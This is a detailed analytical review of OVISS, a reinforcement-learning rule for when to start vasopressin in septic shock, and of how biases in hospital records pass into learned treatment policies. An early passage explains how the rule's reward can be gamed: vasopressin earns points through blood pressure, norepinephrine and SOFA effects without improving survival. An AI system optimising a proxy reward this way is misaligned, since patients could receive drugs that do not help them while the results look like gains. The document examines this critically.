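The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 appraisal for intensive care doctors, lists the rewards used in training. A death subtracts 20 points, and each hour of survival adds 1. A fall in the SOFA score within six hours adds 3 points. A fall in lactate, a fall in the norepinephrine dose and a rise in mean arterial pressure (MAP) to at least 65 mm Hg add 1 point each. Before discounting, the points for survival and death therefore total 24 both for a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours and for one who dies after 44.

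Vasopressin can earn up to 5 of these points without making survival more likely. It raises blood pressure and lets staff reduce norepinephrine, each of which earns a point. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin can also lower the score and earn 3 more. *ABC’S of AI*, which uses OVISS as its worked example, warns that small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. Side effects, such as loss of blood flow to the fingers or bowel, carry no penalty. Training may therefore have favoured vasopressin even where it did not help patients survive.

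### Vasopressin for most patients

In the external data, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. The table shows median values when clinicians started the drug and when they would have started it under the rule.

| At the start of vasopressin | Clinicians | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
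| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The clinicians' column covers only the 31% of patients who received vasopressin, while the rule's column includes many whose doctors never gave it and who were probably less sick. The lower doses and scores therefore don't simply mean that the rule would start vasopressin sooner in the same patients.

Clinicians' decisions often differed from the rule's recommendations, both in which patients received vasopressin and in when they received it. Kalimouttou and colleagues report that clinicians gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them (14%). If all 2,362 belong to the external data, clinicians gave vasopressin to 27% of the patients for whom the rule recommended it and to 62% of those for whom it did not. Part of this difference may arise because some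 clinicians started the drug before the rule would have recommended it.

The rule may also start vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses because of practice at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Clinicians there started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.60 at the Pennsylvania hospitals in the external data. The California training records therefore included many early starts but probably few late ones.

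### Would hospitals become more alike?

Kalimouttou and colleagues did not estimate how much of the variation in vasopressin use lies between hospitals. Their figures for the three external datasets allow only a rough comparison.

| Records | Given vasopressin: clinicians | Given vasopressin: rule | Median norepinephrine dose at start: clinicians | Median norepinephrine dose at start: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
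| Boston, 1 hospital | 49% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| National database, 208 hospitals | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pennsylvania, 18 hospitals | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The article reports 47% for clinicians in Boston, but its counts (1,485 of 3,056 patients) give 49%. Based on those counts, the gap between the highest and lowest shares of patients treated would shrink from 29 percentage points to less than 3.

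Starting doses would converge much less. The highest median dose is 2.4 times the lowest for clinicians and 2.2 times the lowest for the rule. Among individual patients, the middle half of starting doses runs from 0.17 to 0.69 for clinicians and from 0.08 to 0.45 for the rule, so the rule's range is wider in relative terms. Some of this spread could be noise, and some could be sensible adaptation to each patient, since the rule also considers lactate, organ failure and time since shock began.

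This uniformity is not evidence that the advice is right, because a rule that gave vasopressin to everyone on norepinephrine would produce 100% in every row of the table.

The clinicians' 29-point gap reflects differences in the years and patients each dataset covers, as well as differences in practice. In-hospital mortality ranged from 28% in the national database to 43% in Pennsylvania. The national database supplied only about four patients per hospital, too few to measure differences between its hospitals.

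### Lower mortality when care matched the rule

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which clinicians acted as the rule recommended with hours in which they did not, adjusting for the patient's changing condition. The odds of death in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died. Applying the odds ratio to that rate would give a mortality of roughly 36%, or 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients.

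The rule also scored 31 reward points more than clinicians under weighted importance sampling (interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients held back from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). These points combine survival with blood pressure, drug doses and laboratory results, so they can't be converted into lives saved. The rule was also designed to increase this same reward.

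Care that matched the rule was even more strongly associated with avoiding dialysis or similar kidney treatment (odds ratio 0.47, 0.46 to 0.49), but that interval looks too narrow. At most 1,469 external patients began such treatment after shock onset. With that many events, even an ideally balanced comparison would give an interval of about 0.42 to 0.52. The analysis may have counted repeated hours from the same patient as independent observations.

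The association with mortality disappeared among patients whose clinicians started vasopressin within 12 hours, so it seems to depend on patients who received it later or not at all. Clinicians often start a second drug late because a patient has deteriorated, and such patients are more likely to die regardless of when they receive it.

Care that matches a much simpler rule can look at least as good as care that matches the learned one. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports on 155 patients in an intensive care unit whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Among patients whose care followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when care did not follow the protocol.

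The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never reached the threshold. Their care counted as a match because they needed little norepinephrine and received no vasopressin. In OVISS too, an hour counts as a match when the rule does not recommend vasopressin and clinicians do not start it. Both analyses adjusted for severity, but neither could adjust for signs of illness missing from the records.

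### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here the odds ratio is 0.81, so the risk ratio is about 0.90, and its inverse is 1.11. The E-value is 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the odds ratio's confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result statistically non-significant.

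To create a false benefit, the factor would have to raise the risk of death and be more common among patients whose care departed from the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead describe a factor that raises both the risk of death and adherence to the rule, which would hide a benefit.

Source control, such as draining an abscess or removing infected tissue, is a plausible example, because the records used in OVISS did not include its timing. Suppose late source control doubles the risk of death. If it affected 40% of patients whose care departed from the rule and 26% of the others, average mortality would be 1.40/1.26, or 1.11, times as high in the first group. That would account for the whole association even if vasopressin had no effect. *ABC’S of AI* points out that the records also lacked the timing and choice of antibiotics.

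Two further checks provide little reassurance. In one, Kalimouttou and colleagues found no clear link between matching the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But sicker patients are more likely to die in any hour, odd or even, so this check would not detect hidden differences in severity.

The other check tested a rule of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. The researchers assumed this rule would not affect mortality, and they found no clear association (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). However, if early vasopressin helped most patients, the rule should have shown a benefit.

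Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention to the patient, and that the rule would need randomised trials before being used at the bedside. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

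### Other settings and simpler rules

The association with mortality weakened when Kalimouttou and colleagues changed the model or the adjustment.

| Version of the analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pennsylvania only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
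| 2-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

The result for the lower discount factor is less damaging than it looks, because a lower factor gives less weight to later rewards. With hourly steps, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 hours at a discount factor of 0.99, and after about 14 hours at 0.95. At 0.95, a death five days away hardly affects training, so the resulting rule might well do less to prevent deaths. *ABC’S of AI* describes all the factors tested, down to 0.90, as heavily favouring long-term rewards, but at 0.90 a reward loses half its weight in less than 7 hours.

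The other two changes to the model are more worrying, because there is no strong medical reason to reconsider vasopressin every hour rather than every two, and the original reward weights had no empirical basis. But equal weights make death count for less, so that version isn't an ideal test either. *ABC’S of AI* recommends a reward in which other improvements can never outweigh a death.

The learned rule did better than three simple rules, but those were weak comparisons. The simple rules were to start vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when MAP was below 65 mm Hg at least 12 hours after shock began. All three were associated with higher mortality than clinicians' usual decisions. *ABC’S of AI* suggests fairer comparisons, such as starting at a norepinephrine dose above 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours after shock began. Hospitals could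 adopt a simple rule more easily, so the learned rule would need to outperform one of these to justify its complexity.

Some of the patients may also not have had septic shock. According to *ABC’S of AI*, it cannot be reliably identified from the Boston and national databases. Median lactate at onset was 1.8 mmol/L in both, and the definition of septic shock requires more than 2, though some patients may have passed that level later. The records also show 1% of Boston patients on a ventilator at onset, compared with 57% in Pennsylvania, probably due more to differences in recording than in care.

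### The VASST and VANISH trials

Randomised trials have tested vasopressin but not the learned rule. The largest early trial, VASST, published in 2008, enrolled 778 patients with septic shock. Critical Care Reviews describes it as a double-blind trial at 27 centres in Canada, Australia and the United States. VASST compared low-dose vasopressin with norepinephrine in patients already receiving at least 5 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. Vasopressin did not reduce mortality overall.

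The result was more favourable in patients with less severe shock, who were receiving less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. Among them, 26.5% of the vasopressin group and 35.7% of the norepinephrine group died within 28 days (P = 0.05), according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. For an 80 kg patient, 15 micrograms a minute is 0.19 µg/kg/min, close to the median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup result in support of their rule, but the test for whether vasopressin's effect differed between patients with less and more severe shock gave P = 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance.

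VASST also did not test early treatment. The vasopressin group started the drug a mean of 11.9 hours after meeting the entry criteria, as NEJM Clinician notes. VANISH, published in 2016, came closer, with patients starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. Fewer patients given vasopressin needed dialysis or similar treatment, a result in the same direction as the kidney result in OVISS, but VANISH did not show lower overall mortality.

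A meta-analysis of trials of vasopressin and related drugs, cited in *ABC'S of AI*, found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). Applied to the 41% mortality in the OVISS external data, that would give a mortality of about 39%, with a plausible range of 35% to 42%. The roughly 36% implied by OVISS is near the low end of that range.

Results from observational studies of vasopressin timing are mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) summarises one in which starting vasopressin within six hours was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.69, 0.57 to 0.83). Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes survival to how sick patients were when they started the drug rather than to its exact timing.

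### A randomised test of earlier vasopressin

A later trial, VASSPR, compared two thresholds for starting vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). Each hospital's standard alternated monthly between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min in norepinephrine equivalents and starting it at 0.4. The threshold each hospital used first was chosen at random, and doctors could depart from the standard for individual patients.

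Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (October 2026) reported that earlier vasopressin brought no benefit among 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals. This description matches VASSPR. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported that neither mortality nor other outcomes improved.

This result is strong evidence against a large average benefit from starting earlier. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients and otherwise similar assumptions, the trial could have detected a difference of about 4 percentage points, which is smaller than the 5 points implied by OVISS. However, doctors who ignored the assigned threshold would have made any true difference harder to detect.

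VASSPR is also relevant to how much variation between hospitals matters. If starting vasopressin at 0.1 and at 0.4 µg/kg/min gives similar results on average, making every hospital use one threshold within that range would narrow variation without saving many lives. The trial did not test later starts, such as at 0.68 µg/kg/min, the median among clinicians in the national database.

The learned rule could still be useful if starting early helps some patients and harms others. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that in OVISS, outcomes were worse when vasopressin started even earlier than the rule advised. This is consistent with the best start time differing between patients, but it is weak evidence because Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern even for random doses.

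Only a trial that assigns patients to the learned rule can show whether its timing of vasopressin for each patient helps. HospiMedica reports that the researchers plan to introduce the rule in clinical settings. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a separate pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, which uses the electronic record system to randomise a planned 300 patients to early or later vasopressin. That pilot tests timing in general, not the rule.

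## How biases in the records pass into a learned policy

Hospital records reflect treatment that was sometimes unequal and measurements that were sometimes wrong. A policy trained on these records can reproduce both problems. If many hospitals use the policy, a problem in one hospital's records can affect treatment at all of them.

### Unequal treatment

Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but doctors start a vasopressor early in 55% of one group and 45% of the other. A model trained to imitate doctors will learn both rates if it can tell the groups apart. If it always recommends each group's more common choice, it will recommend early treatment for everyone in the first group and no one in the second, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

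Offline reinforcement learning copies treatment less directly, because it also uses outcomes. If early treatment saves lives and the records include enough treated patients from both groups, the policy may recommend it equally to both. But the methods that keep a policy close to recorded practice exclude or penalise treatments that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients. If doctors withheld a treatment from one group, the policy may therefore not recommend it to that group.

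Treatment of septic shock has differed by race and age. Lagu, Rothberg and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in the care of septic shock*, studied 22,702 patients at 192 American hospitals between 2004 and 2006. Black patients had lower odds than White patients of receiving hydrocortisone, a steroid (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.95). Patients aged 75 or older had lower odds of receiving it than those under 45 (0.65, 0.56 to 0.75). The racial gap was wider for activated protein C (0.70), but less treatment with this drug did not mean worse care, since its manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after a trial found no benefit.

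*Racial Disparities in Invasive ICU Treatments Among Septic Patients* (2023) analysed 23,914 admissions in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities had lower odds than White patients of receiving a vasopressor on the first day (odds ratio 0.87, 0.76 to 0.94), but by the fourth day the difference was no longer clear (0.95, 0.87 to 1.01). If 60% of White patients received the drug on the first day, an odds ratio of 0.87 would mean that about 57% of comparable minority patients did.

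Differences in why patients entered intensive care may explain part of that gap. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) describes 15,601 patients with sepsis in the same database. Admission was planned for 20% of White patients and 11% of the others. Planned admissions often follow major surgery, after which vasopressors are common. Patients who were not White also received more fluid on their first day in intensive care (a median of 2,060 mL, compared with 1,690 mL), so some of their doctors may have given fluid where other doctors gave a vasopressor.

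*The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* (Koköfer, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2023) found no such gap in eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals. Among 17,949 patients with sepsis, 32% of White patients and 32% of African American patients received a vasopressor, and 16% of each group died in hospital. The study did not adjust the treatment rates for severity, and it could not detect unequal decisions about who entered intensive care.

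Women may receive less treatment than men at some points and more at others. In *Sepsis Presentation, Interventions, and Outcome Differences Among Men and Women*, O'Brien and Schrock (2025) matched 920,160 emergency patients and found that 16.5% of women and 17.6% of men received a vasopressor. Women also died slightly less often. They had lower lactate, and the study had no severity scores, so they may have needed the drug less.

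For fluid, the difference ran the other way. *Association Between Preexisting Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction and Fluid Administration* (Powell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 2,300 patients with septic shock in one Pennsylvania health system. Men had lower odds than women of receiving 30 mL/kg within six hours (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.87), while White and Black patients did not clearly differ. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so an 80-year-old's odds were roughly two thirds of a 60-year-old's.

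Body weight is a likely reason for the difference between men and women, because heavier patients need more fluid to reach 30 mL/kg and the analysis did not adjust for weight. *Relationship Between Fluid Administration During the First Three Hours of Sepsis Resuscitation* also found that, among 172 patients, those with a body mass index of 25 or more were less likely to receive the full dose. The AI Clinician's fluid levels are in millilitres, not millilitres per kilogram, so a policy like it could copy this pattern. It is unclear whether that would be a fault, since guidelines allow a lower dose for obese patients.

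Studies of patients' language have found smaller differences. In *A health equity monitoring framework based on process mining*, patients who did not speak English waited longer for a ventilator, but the timing of other treatments was similar. *Limited English Proficiency and Sepsis Mortality by Race and Ethnicity* found no significant overall difference in deaths by English proficiency among 2,709 patients.

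### Why deleting race does not remove the gap

Developers can leave race out of a policy's inputs, but other inputs may reveal it. Suppose two groups of equal size are equally ill, and doctors treat 60% of group A early but only 40% of group B. A feature with no medical importance, such as a phrase in the notes, appears in the records of 20% of group A and 80% of group B.

Most patients with the feature belong to group B, so doctors treated 44% of them early, compared with 56% of patients without it. An imitation model that is given the feature but not the patient's race will learn those two rates. If it samples treatments at those rates, it will treat about 54% of group A and 46% of group B early, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to about 7. If it always picks the more common decision for patients with the same feature status, it will give early treatment only to patients without the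 feature, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the gap will grow to 60 points.

Vital signs can reveal a patient's race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, trained models on the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation of 844 Black and 844 White patients, matched for age, sex, diagnosis and severity. Given one random patient from each group, the best model would identify the Black patient 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Among patients with sepsis, the figure was 71%.

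Clinical notes contain even more information about race. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports 83% for notes in the Boston database, and 73% after removing the 25 words most predictive of each race. Physicians guessed patients' race correctly only 54% of the time, so a doctor who reviews the notes is unlikely to notice what a model can detect. This is a concern for policies that use text, including the one by Tan and colleagues, whose reward comes from discharge summaries.

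A model that could predict race does not necessarily use that information when recommending treatment. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much the race variable itself changes predictions. They trained two models on visits to a Boston emergency department, where 43% of White patients and 29% of Black patients were admitted. Adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients.

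If the model with race reproduces the actual rates, the model without race would still predict a gap of about 10 points, compared with the original 15. Differences in age or symptoms may justify part of the remaining gap, but the predictions do not distinguish justified differences from habit. Both models had an accuracy of 76.8%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that their predictions for the groups differed.

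### Unequal measurement

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it can read too high in people with darker skin. ContagionLive's *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Diagnosis for Unbiased Care* describes a study in which oximeters missed low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. In the matched patients that Velichkovska and colleagues studied, oxygen saturation measured in arterial blood was almost the same for Black and White patients (97.6% and 97.4%), but the typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients.

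A reading that is too high makes a patient's lungs look healthier than they are, so a dosing policy might recommend another litre of fluid for someone whose lungs are already filling with fluid. The error also affects training, because two patients can have the same recorded state when one is sicker. If the sicker patient dies, the algorithm may attribute the death to the treatment.

Arterial blood samples measure oxygen saturation more accurately than oximeters, but staff take them mainly from sicker patients, so using them in place of oximeter readings would leave many patients without a value. Correcting oximeter readings by race would mean keeping race as an input instead of deleting it, and race is only a rough guide to skin colour. Arterial values also still contain some racial information. In the models that used oxygen saturation without blood pressure, the chance of identifying the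 Black patient fell from 72% with oximeter readings to 60% with arterial values.

The SOFA score, by contrast, can overestimate how ill African American patients are. In the eICU data, they had a median score of 6, compared with 5 for White patients, but the same hospital mortality. Koköfer and colleagues suggest that creatinine, a waste product cleared by the kidneys, may explain the difference in scores. Creatinine counts towards SOFA, and African American patients had higher levels on average, but chronic kidney disease can raise it without any new organ failure. A policy that uses both SOFA and oximeter readings could overestimate one part of a patient's illness and underestimate another, which makes the net effect on the recommended dose hard to predict.

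Doctors also decide which tests to order, so a missing value is rarely missing by chance. Pradhan and colleagues found that Black patients had slightly higher odds than White patients of a lactate test on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 1.06 to 1.34). Women had about 6% fewer repeat tests than men, and patients with planned admissions had 70% more repeat tests than other patients. Neither race nor English proficiency clearly affected the number of repeat tests.

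These differences by race and sex are probably too small to change many recommendations. If men have three lactate tests a day, 6% fewer tests would lengthen the average interval from 8 hours to about 8.5. The larger danger is that many developers assume a missing result was normal. They can instead give the policy an input showing whether staff did the test, but its advice would then depend on how worried the doctor was and on the hospital's testing routine.

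### The hospital as a hidden cause

Pooling records from several hospitals can create a false treatment effect. Suppose hospitals A and B each treat 1,000 patients with septic shock. Mortality is 20% at hospital A and 40% at hospital B, because hospital A has more nurses and finds sepsis earlier. Hospital A gives early vasopressors to 80% of its patients and hospital B to 20%, but the timing makes no difference to survival at either hospital. In the pooled records, mortality is nevertheless 24% among patients who received early vasopressors and 36% among those who did not.

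| | Deaths with early vasopressors | Deaths with late vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Hospital B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Both | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

An algorithm that does not account for which hospital treated each patient will estimate that early vasopressors reduce mortality by 12 percentage points and will recommend them for everyone. If these are annual figures, Hospital B would then change the treatment of 800 patients a year without preventing any deaths.

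Off-policy evaluation could repeat the error. Half of all patients received early vasopressors, so an analyst who ignores the hospital would give each of those patients a weight of 2. The analyst would then estimate mortality under the new policy at 24%, compared with 30% in practice. If the analyst instead uses each hospital's probability of early treatment, the weights are 1.25 at hospital A and 5 at hospital B. The estimate is (160 × 1.25 + 80 × 5)/2,000, or 30%, which correctly shows no benefit.

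The same mechanism can produce racial gaps in treatment and deaths even if each hospital treats all its patients alike. If most Black patients went to hospital B, they would receive early vasopressors less often and die more often. Koköfer and colleagues describe a study of more than 4 million patients in which hospitals that mainly served minority patients had higher mortality for patients of every race. A policy trained on such data might correct the gap in treatment but leave the gap in deaths unchanged, because the staffing would stay the same.

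Comparing patients only within the same hospital removes this bias, but it needs enough patients on each treatment there. Treatment differences within a hospital also depend more on doctors' decisions about individual patients, so confounding by unrecorded severity may get worse.

### Outcomes that depend on care decisions

Researchers train many policies using death as a measure of how well earlier treatment worked, but deaths in intensive care often follow a decision to withdraw life support. Suppose 30% of patients in each of two equally ill groups would die within 90 days if they received full treatment. Doctors and families withdraw life support from 10% of the first group and 4% of the second. All of these patients die, but half would have survived with full treatment. Recorded mortality is then 35% in the first group and 32% in the second. If the first group also tended to receive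 vasopressors later, an algorithm could attribute the 3-point difference to the delay.

End-of-life decisions differ between groups in real records. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* cites earlier work that found racial differences in end-of-life care in MIMIC-III, the database used to train the AI Clinician. *Racial Disparities in Septic Shock Outcomes* covers about 2.8 million American patients from 2016 to 2020. Minority patients in that study received vasopressors more often than White patients did, but had fewer palliative care consultations. A higher rate of vasopressor use can therefore reflect later or fewer decisions to stop treatment, as well as faster treatment of shock.

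The order of events in the records can also bias a learned policy. When a team moves a dying patient to comfort care, it stops the vasopressor and the patient dies soon afterwards. A value-maximising algorithm may learn that stopping the vasopressor caused the death, while an imitation-learning algorithm may learn to stop vasopressors in very severe shock.

Ending each record at the decision to limit treatment would remove these last steps, but only if the database includes the time of that decision. The eICU study had no data on treatment limits. Excluding patients whose treatment was limited creates another bias, because it removes many of the deaths. If a patient deteriorates because vasopressors were started late, and the family then chooses comfort care, excluding that patient would hide the harm.

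A reward can also be a poor proxy for health. Velichkovska and colleagues describe an example, published by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, in which an algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, and the bias halved the number of Black patients who qualified for extra care. Even an accurate prediction of cost could be unfair, because cost depends on how much care people receive as well as how ill they are.

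Rewards for sepsis policies use similar proxies for a patient's health. OVISS rewarded a falling norepinephrine dose, but nurses and doctors set the dose, and some units reduce it sooner than others. A fall in lactate can earn a reward only if someone repeats the test. A reward based on survival alone avoids these problems, although it still depends on decisions about life support.

### One hospital's patients

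Researchers have trained most sepsis policies on MIMIC records, which come from one Boston hospital. Pradhan and colleagues studied patients with sepsis from 2008 to 2019, before the current guidelines on fluid and vasopressin, and 82% of those patients were White.

Dividing patients by treatment quickly reduces the number from smaller demographic groups in each category. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a 2026 study, compared three ways of increasing vasopressor treatment. Its three treatment groups included 132, 71 and 29 Black patients in the Boston data, and 39, 4 and 4 in the eICU data. If 40% of a group of 29 patients die, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. In a group of four, one extra death raises mortality by 25 percentage points.

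Intensive care records also omit patients who never reached intensive care. In *Sex differences in sepsis outcomes across the lifespan*, a German study of 159,684 patients with sepsis, 29.7% of women and 37.9% of men received intensive care. The women were older and less often had septic shock, so the gap does not prove unfair selection. But if doctors admit women only when they are sicker, a policy trained on intensive care records will learn from an unusually sick group of women, and its advice may be wrong for women who arrive in an emergency department.

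A policy learned at a hospital with intensive care beds and ventilators could recommend fluid volumes that are dangerous where these are scarce, as the Zambian trial suggests.

Adding hospitals from different places would make the sample more representative, but differences between hospitals can then be mistaken for treatment effects, and norepinephrine doses recorded in different units can cause errors. Duplicating the records of smaller groups is easier but adds no new information, because each copy repeats the decision made for the original patient. When Licoppe and colleagues did this to balance the racial groups, adding race to the model still widened the predicted gap between White and Black patients by 4.7 points, compared with 5.0 without the duplication.

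### Equal rates and equal benefit

Developers often test fairness by comparing how often a policy recommends a treatment to each group. Suppose early vasopressors help only patients in severe shock, who make up 40% of group A and 60% of group B. A policy that recommends them for 50% of each group passes the test. Even if it chooses patients as well as possible, 10% of group A will receive vasopressors unnecessarily, and 10% of group B will need them but not receive them.

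Patient groups differ in how ill they are when treatment starts. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Sepsis Diagnosis and Treatment in the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 41,164 patients in one American health system. Black patients had 17% higher odds than White patients of being in septic shock on arrival. Equal vasopressor rates in that system could therefore mean that Black patients received too little.

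A better test is whether following the policy improves survival equally in each group. Struja, Matos and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to existing treatments in *Evaluating equitable care in the ICU*. Among 19,419 admissions in the Boston database, they found no difference between White and minority patients in the effect of vasopressors, ventilators or dialysis on mortality.

The similar average effects across groups are only weak reassurance, because the analysis found no measurable benefit from the treatments overall. Vasopressors can keep a patient in severe shock alive, so unrecorded severity may have hidden their benefit. The treatments may also have helped the sickest patients while doing little for borderline ones. In either case, the similarity does not show that each group received the drug when it needed it.

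A large difference in benefit between groups can also go undetected when one group is small. Suppose care that follows a policy lowers mortality from 30% to 25% in White patients and has no effect in Black patients. A study compares patients whose care followed the policy with patients whose care did not, and each arm has 4,000 White and 100 Black patients. The standard error of the difference in benefit between White and Black patients is about 6.6 percentage points, larger than the true difference of 5. Even with no confounding, the study would have only about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

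A confidence interval is therefore more informative than a statement that subgroups did not differ, including for learned rules such as OVISS. In this example, the estimated effect in Black patients would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the study could not rule out serious harm.

### Correcting a policy

A developer can build a fairness target into training. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this for a programme managing the care of Americans on low incomes. The method sets a separate safety threshold for each group, adjusted to equalise a chosen measure, such as harm, across groups. Basu, Patel and colleagues report that it scored better on fairness measures than two other methods and had a similar estimated value. They tested it on past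 care-management records, and care-management decisions are very different from changing a vasopressor dose during shock.

Separate thresholds for different groups can also conflict with the aim of making treatment more uniform, because two patients with the same recorded blood pressure, lactate and illness history could receive different advice. That may be right if the same oximeter reading corresponds to different blood oxygen levels in the two patients, but wrong if the threshold only compensates for a shortage of data.

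Equalising one measure between groups can worsen another. Suppose a policy allows a treatment only if its estimated risk is below 10%, and 70% of group A's cases qualify but only 50% of group B's. Raising group B's limit until 70% of its cases qualify would equalise access, but it would also allow riskier treatment in group B. The risk estimates rely on recorded outcomes, so adjusting the limits cannot correct a bias in those outcomes.

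### The case for one explicit policy

Supporters of a shared policy can reasonably argue that it is easier to inspect for bias than the habits of thousands of doctors. A developer can run a policy on 10,000 records, change only the recorded sex, age or weight, and count how many recommendations change. Nobody can repeat a real bedside decision this way. In the Pennsylvania study of steroids, doctors had an average of about 31 patients. If one patient in ten were Black, a typical doctor would have treated about three Black patients, far too few to reveal a bias in that doctor's decisions.

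Changing one input tests only whether the policy uses it directly. Changing recorded race has no effect on a policy that never receives race as an input, even if oximeter readings or notes act as proxies for it. An audit also has to compare recommendations among similarly ill patients, then check whether the recommended treatment benefits each group. Checking for benefit requires outcome data and has the same problems with confounding and small samples as any other study.

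A learned model can also help audit care without recommending treatment. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, propose training an imitation model on one group of patients with sepsis and applying it to another. For example, a model trained on men's records could predict the vasopressor dose each woman would have received if doctors had treated her like a man with the same recorded condition. A consistent gap between predicted and actual doses would suggest either unequal treatment or a difference in illness missing from the records.

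This work is still preliminary. Jeong and colleagues found in simple plots that women tended to receive less vasopressor than men, while fluid was similar for most of the period, but they did not report the gap between predicted and actual treatment. An audit of this kind is less risky than a dosing policy because a mistake would result in a misleading report rather than directly causing a wrong dose.

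An explicit policy is also easier to correct. If auditors find that it underdoses heavier patients, one software update can change its advice at every hospital, whereas changing doctors' habits means persuading them one at a time. But before anyone finds the error, the policy may affect far more patients than a single biased doctor could.

Whether an audit finds an error also depends on which patients it includes. The eICU database does not separately identify patients of mixed ethnic background, and Pradhan and colleagues excluded patients whose race was unknown or listed as "other". If a hospital's audit leaves out the same patients, it cannot detect whether the policy gives them worse advice.

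## What clinicians do with the recommendations, and how a trial could measure the effect

Clinicians can accept, adjust, delay or ignore a dosing policy's advice, so patients' treatment follows what Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls a joint human–AI policy. How much a policy shared by hospitals narrows the variation between them depends on how closely clinicians follow it and whether they do so to a similar degree at each hospital.

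### How far doctors move towards the advice

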